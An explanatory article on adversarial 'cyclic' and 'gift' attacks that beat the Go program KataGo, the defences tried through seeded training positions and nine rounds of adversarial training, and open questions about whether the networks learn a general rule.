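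Wu reports that within two months the seeds had dramatically changed KataGo's move probabilities and evaluations in many ring positions, and that both were still improving with each new network. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo had only 32 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the seeded networks. It still won by capturing rings, taking 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. The table includes a "gift" adversary, which doesn't use rings.

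| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again (same as above) | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift (same as above) | 512 | 0 of 200 games |
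| May 2024 | Large-ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Large-ring | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, the developers added positions from the two adversaries that had beaten the December network, and both almost stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues then trained the large-ring adversary, which won more than half its games against KataGo at 65,536 visits, even though KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 visits.

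The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much training with ring positions in the mix as the May 2023 one, but finding a new attack did not take more compute. The large-ring adversary took 293 GPU-days of extra training (a GPU-day is one day's work by a V100 graphics processor), compared with about 1,100 for each of the two retrained adversaries before it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the adversary trained against the December network was slow partly because of its long training schedule, and partly because it found a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. The large-ring adversary also did better against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. So the December network already had the weakness, and the adversary trained against it had missed the stronger attack.

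People can exploit the seeded networks too. Pelrine imitated the large-ring attack and beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### The gift attack

To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started the gift adversary from an early version of the original one, saved before it had learned to use rings. It found a weakness in a situation that Go players call "sending two, returning one":

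1. KataGo plays a pointless stone that lets the adversary capture two stones.
2. The adversary captures them.
3. KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but this would repeat an earlier position of the whole board, which the superko rule forbids.
4. A group of the adversary's that had been dead comes back to life.

KataGo's training included the superko rule, and the network receives an input marking the moves it forbids. A KataGo developer explains the mistake in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the study. The shape occurs fairly often in real games, but usually after a different order of moves, when superko doesn't matter and the shape is harmless. In the adversary's positions, the network's predictions did not change when the developer switched to a different superko rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralised from the harmless cases.

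A count of how often the shape occurs would therefore have shown good coverage. But coverage was poor in the rare cases where the rule reverses the result. Human games probably have the same imbalance, since people also meet the shape mostly when it is harmless. If so, adding more human games would mainly add misleading examples.

The developer also found that older KataGo networks misjudged these positions, so training on rings did not create the problem. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, which makes it easier for search to correct, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply when KataGo has more than 1,024 visits. After KataGo also trained on gift positions, the adversary won none of 200 games. But Tseng and colleagues' next adversary used rings again, so they did not test whether a retrained gift adversary could beat the updated KataGo.

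Training on chosen positions seems to have worked on other narrow weaknesses. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, a member of the team behind the cyclic attack writes that targeted countermeasures have stopped players from consistently beating KataGo with the flying dagger joseki or with ladders. Each of those weaknesses involves a particular sequence or a single tactic. Rings of stones can take many more forms, and fixing the weakness for some forms did not fix it for others.

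### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers used few ring positions because they mainly wanted a strong program. Tseng and colleagues made resistance to attack the priority. They began with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, then repeated two steps:

1. They trained the victim until its results against the current adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
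2. They trained the adversary against the improved victim, until it won most of its games or used up its budget.

In games against the adversary, the victim learned only from its own moves, so those games supplied about 10% of its training data. That is still many times the share of KataGo's games that started from rings.

After nine rounds of this, each new victim won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it trained against, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. But victims rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play ordinary Go badly, and victims with very little search still lost often. This suggests that search was preventing some mistakes that the network still made.

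The adversaries kept finding new rings. One built a very large group inside the victim's ring, while others kept that group small. Two used kos, local fights in which the players take turns capturing a single stone. The last ended up using a small diamond. These differences hardly matter to a person, because one simple defence works against all of these attacks.

That last adversary won 59% of its games against the final victim when the victim had 4,096 visits, and 42% when it had 65,536. No victim had trained against this adversary, so a tenth round of defence might have stopped it. Tseng and colleagues also trained two new adversaries that had never played the earlier victims, which is closer to what a real attacker would do. With the victim at 512 visits, one won 81% of games and the other won 91%.

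The adversary with the 81% win rate led the victim to build a ring containing "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. It is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays in the gap, the player can still connect the pairs. The adversary surrounded the ring and threatened to split one of the joints. The victim defended the joint by filling the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captured the whole ring. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones the adversary had left open to capture.

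The nine rounds gave some protection. The two new adversaries won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, while the original adversary had won 97% against the original network at that setting. The rounds also left the final victim about 107 rating points weaker at 4,096 visits than the network it started from, though still superhuman.

The adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the victim's training compute, but this comparison overstates how thorough the defence was. Most of the victim's 28,296 GPU-days went into the original KataGo network, which had no defence against rings. Training the victim in all nine rounds took only 282 GPU-days, about a fifth of the 1,401 used to train this adversary. Over the nine rounds, training adversaries for the victim to practise against took 18 times as much compute as training the victim itself.

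### Too few kinds of ring, or no general rule?

The victims may still lose because their training covered too few kinds of ring, in which case a large enough variety should eventually solve the problem. Or they may have learned to recognise particular rings without learning to count a ring's liberties correctly whatever its shape. Training on each new set of positions would then fix little beyond those positions.

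The number of possible rings favours the coverage explanation. In *Beyond the Board*, the KataGo developer lists features that change how a fight over a ring works, including the ring's size, whether it has an eye and how large the eye is, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether the ring contains another ring. For example, ten such features with three options each would give 59,049 kinds of ring. If spread evenly, KataGo's 20,000 to 75,000 seeded games would have supplied about one game for each kind, but the real seeds were much less evenly spread.

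There is also some evidence that practice on one kind of ring helps with others. Tseng and colleagues tested the victims from the nine rounds against the retrained adversary that had beaten KataGo's December 2023 network. None of the victims had met this adversary in training, but they did better against it with each round up to the fourth. Wang and colleagues' analysis of KataGo's network also suggests that the practice carries over. Training on ring positions and breaking the ring had similar effects on the parts of layer 26 that respond to rings. This similarity would be less expected if the network had only memorised positions.

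But the victims stopped improving against that adversary after the fourth round, even though they later practised against several more kinds of ring. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that they had not learned the general rule.

A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that a network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner of the board, forget this when the adversary moved to another corner, and repeat the cycle forever. This did not happen in the nine rounds, as later victims still beat the earlier adversaries. But the victims' training data still included games from every earlier round, so they had little opportunity to forget.

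The two explanations are also compatible, because the amount and variety of practice can determine whether a network learns a general rule. Wu argues that a simple method of counting liberties works in more than 99.9% of games, so a correct method that takes up more of the network isn't worth learning. Suppose that rings make up a share f of the training data, that the correct method improves the network's accuracy on them by g, and that it costs an amount c of accuracy on everything else. The correct method is worth learning if

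f · g > (1 − f) · c

When f is 0.1%, g has to be about 1,000 times c, but when f is 10%, it only has to be nine times c. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds should therefore have favoured the correct method much more strongly. But in each round the victim faced one adversary that mostly built one kind of ring. Learning to recognise that kind would bring nearly the same gain, and c would probably be lower, so even a large share of nearly identical rings does little to favour learning the general rule.

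KataGo's seeds came from several sources and were more varied, but they made up only a few tenths of a percent of the games. Neither project combined a large share of ring positions with a wide variety of rings, so the experiments leave open whether coverage could remove the blind spot.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks could fully protect a Go program, because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. Such a collection is hard to get, but people could help build it. Some of KataGo's seeds came from players who were deliberately looking for new kinds of ring. Composing such positions may take far fewer resources than training an adversary to find each one, and they would help much more than ordinary game records.

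Researchers could separate the explanations more directly by sorting ring positions into kinds, using the features in the developer's list. They could then train copies of one network on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds and test them all on kinds that none had seen. If errors on the unseen kinds fell steadily as the number of training kinds grew, adding more would be worthwhile. If errors levelled off early, as the victims' results did after the fourth round, changing the network or the training method would be more promising.

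### KataGo's current networks

KataGo now uses transformers instead of convolutional networks. According to KataGo's training site, the first official version to support them came out on 29 July 2026, and self-play in the public run began switching to them on 25 August. In September the developers described training as healthy but said problems with it were probably keeping the transformers weaker than they should be.

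No one seems to have published a test of these networks against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was vulnerable, but it was much weaker and had never trained on seeded rings, so its losses don't establish how KataGo's transformers would do. The most recent published results are for the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo introduced that month, because they would have had to change their software.

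According to its file name, KataGo's latest network has trained on about 6.5 billion samples, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. If the developers have kept seeding rings at the same rate, the latest network has had nearly three times as much practice with them as the May 2024 network. But practice with rings grew by a larger factor between May 2023 and May 2024, and a new adversary still succeeded.

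Running the existing adversaries against the current networks would be an easy first check. If the adversaries won, the weakness would still be there. Losses would be weak evidence that it was gone, because every seeded network so far has learned to beat the adversaries whose positions it practised on. A stronger test would require retraining the adversaries.
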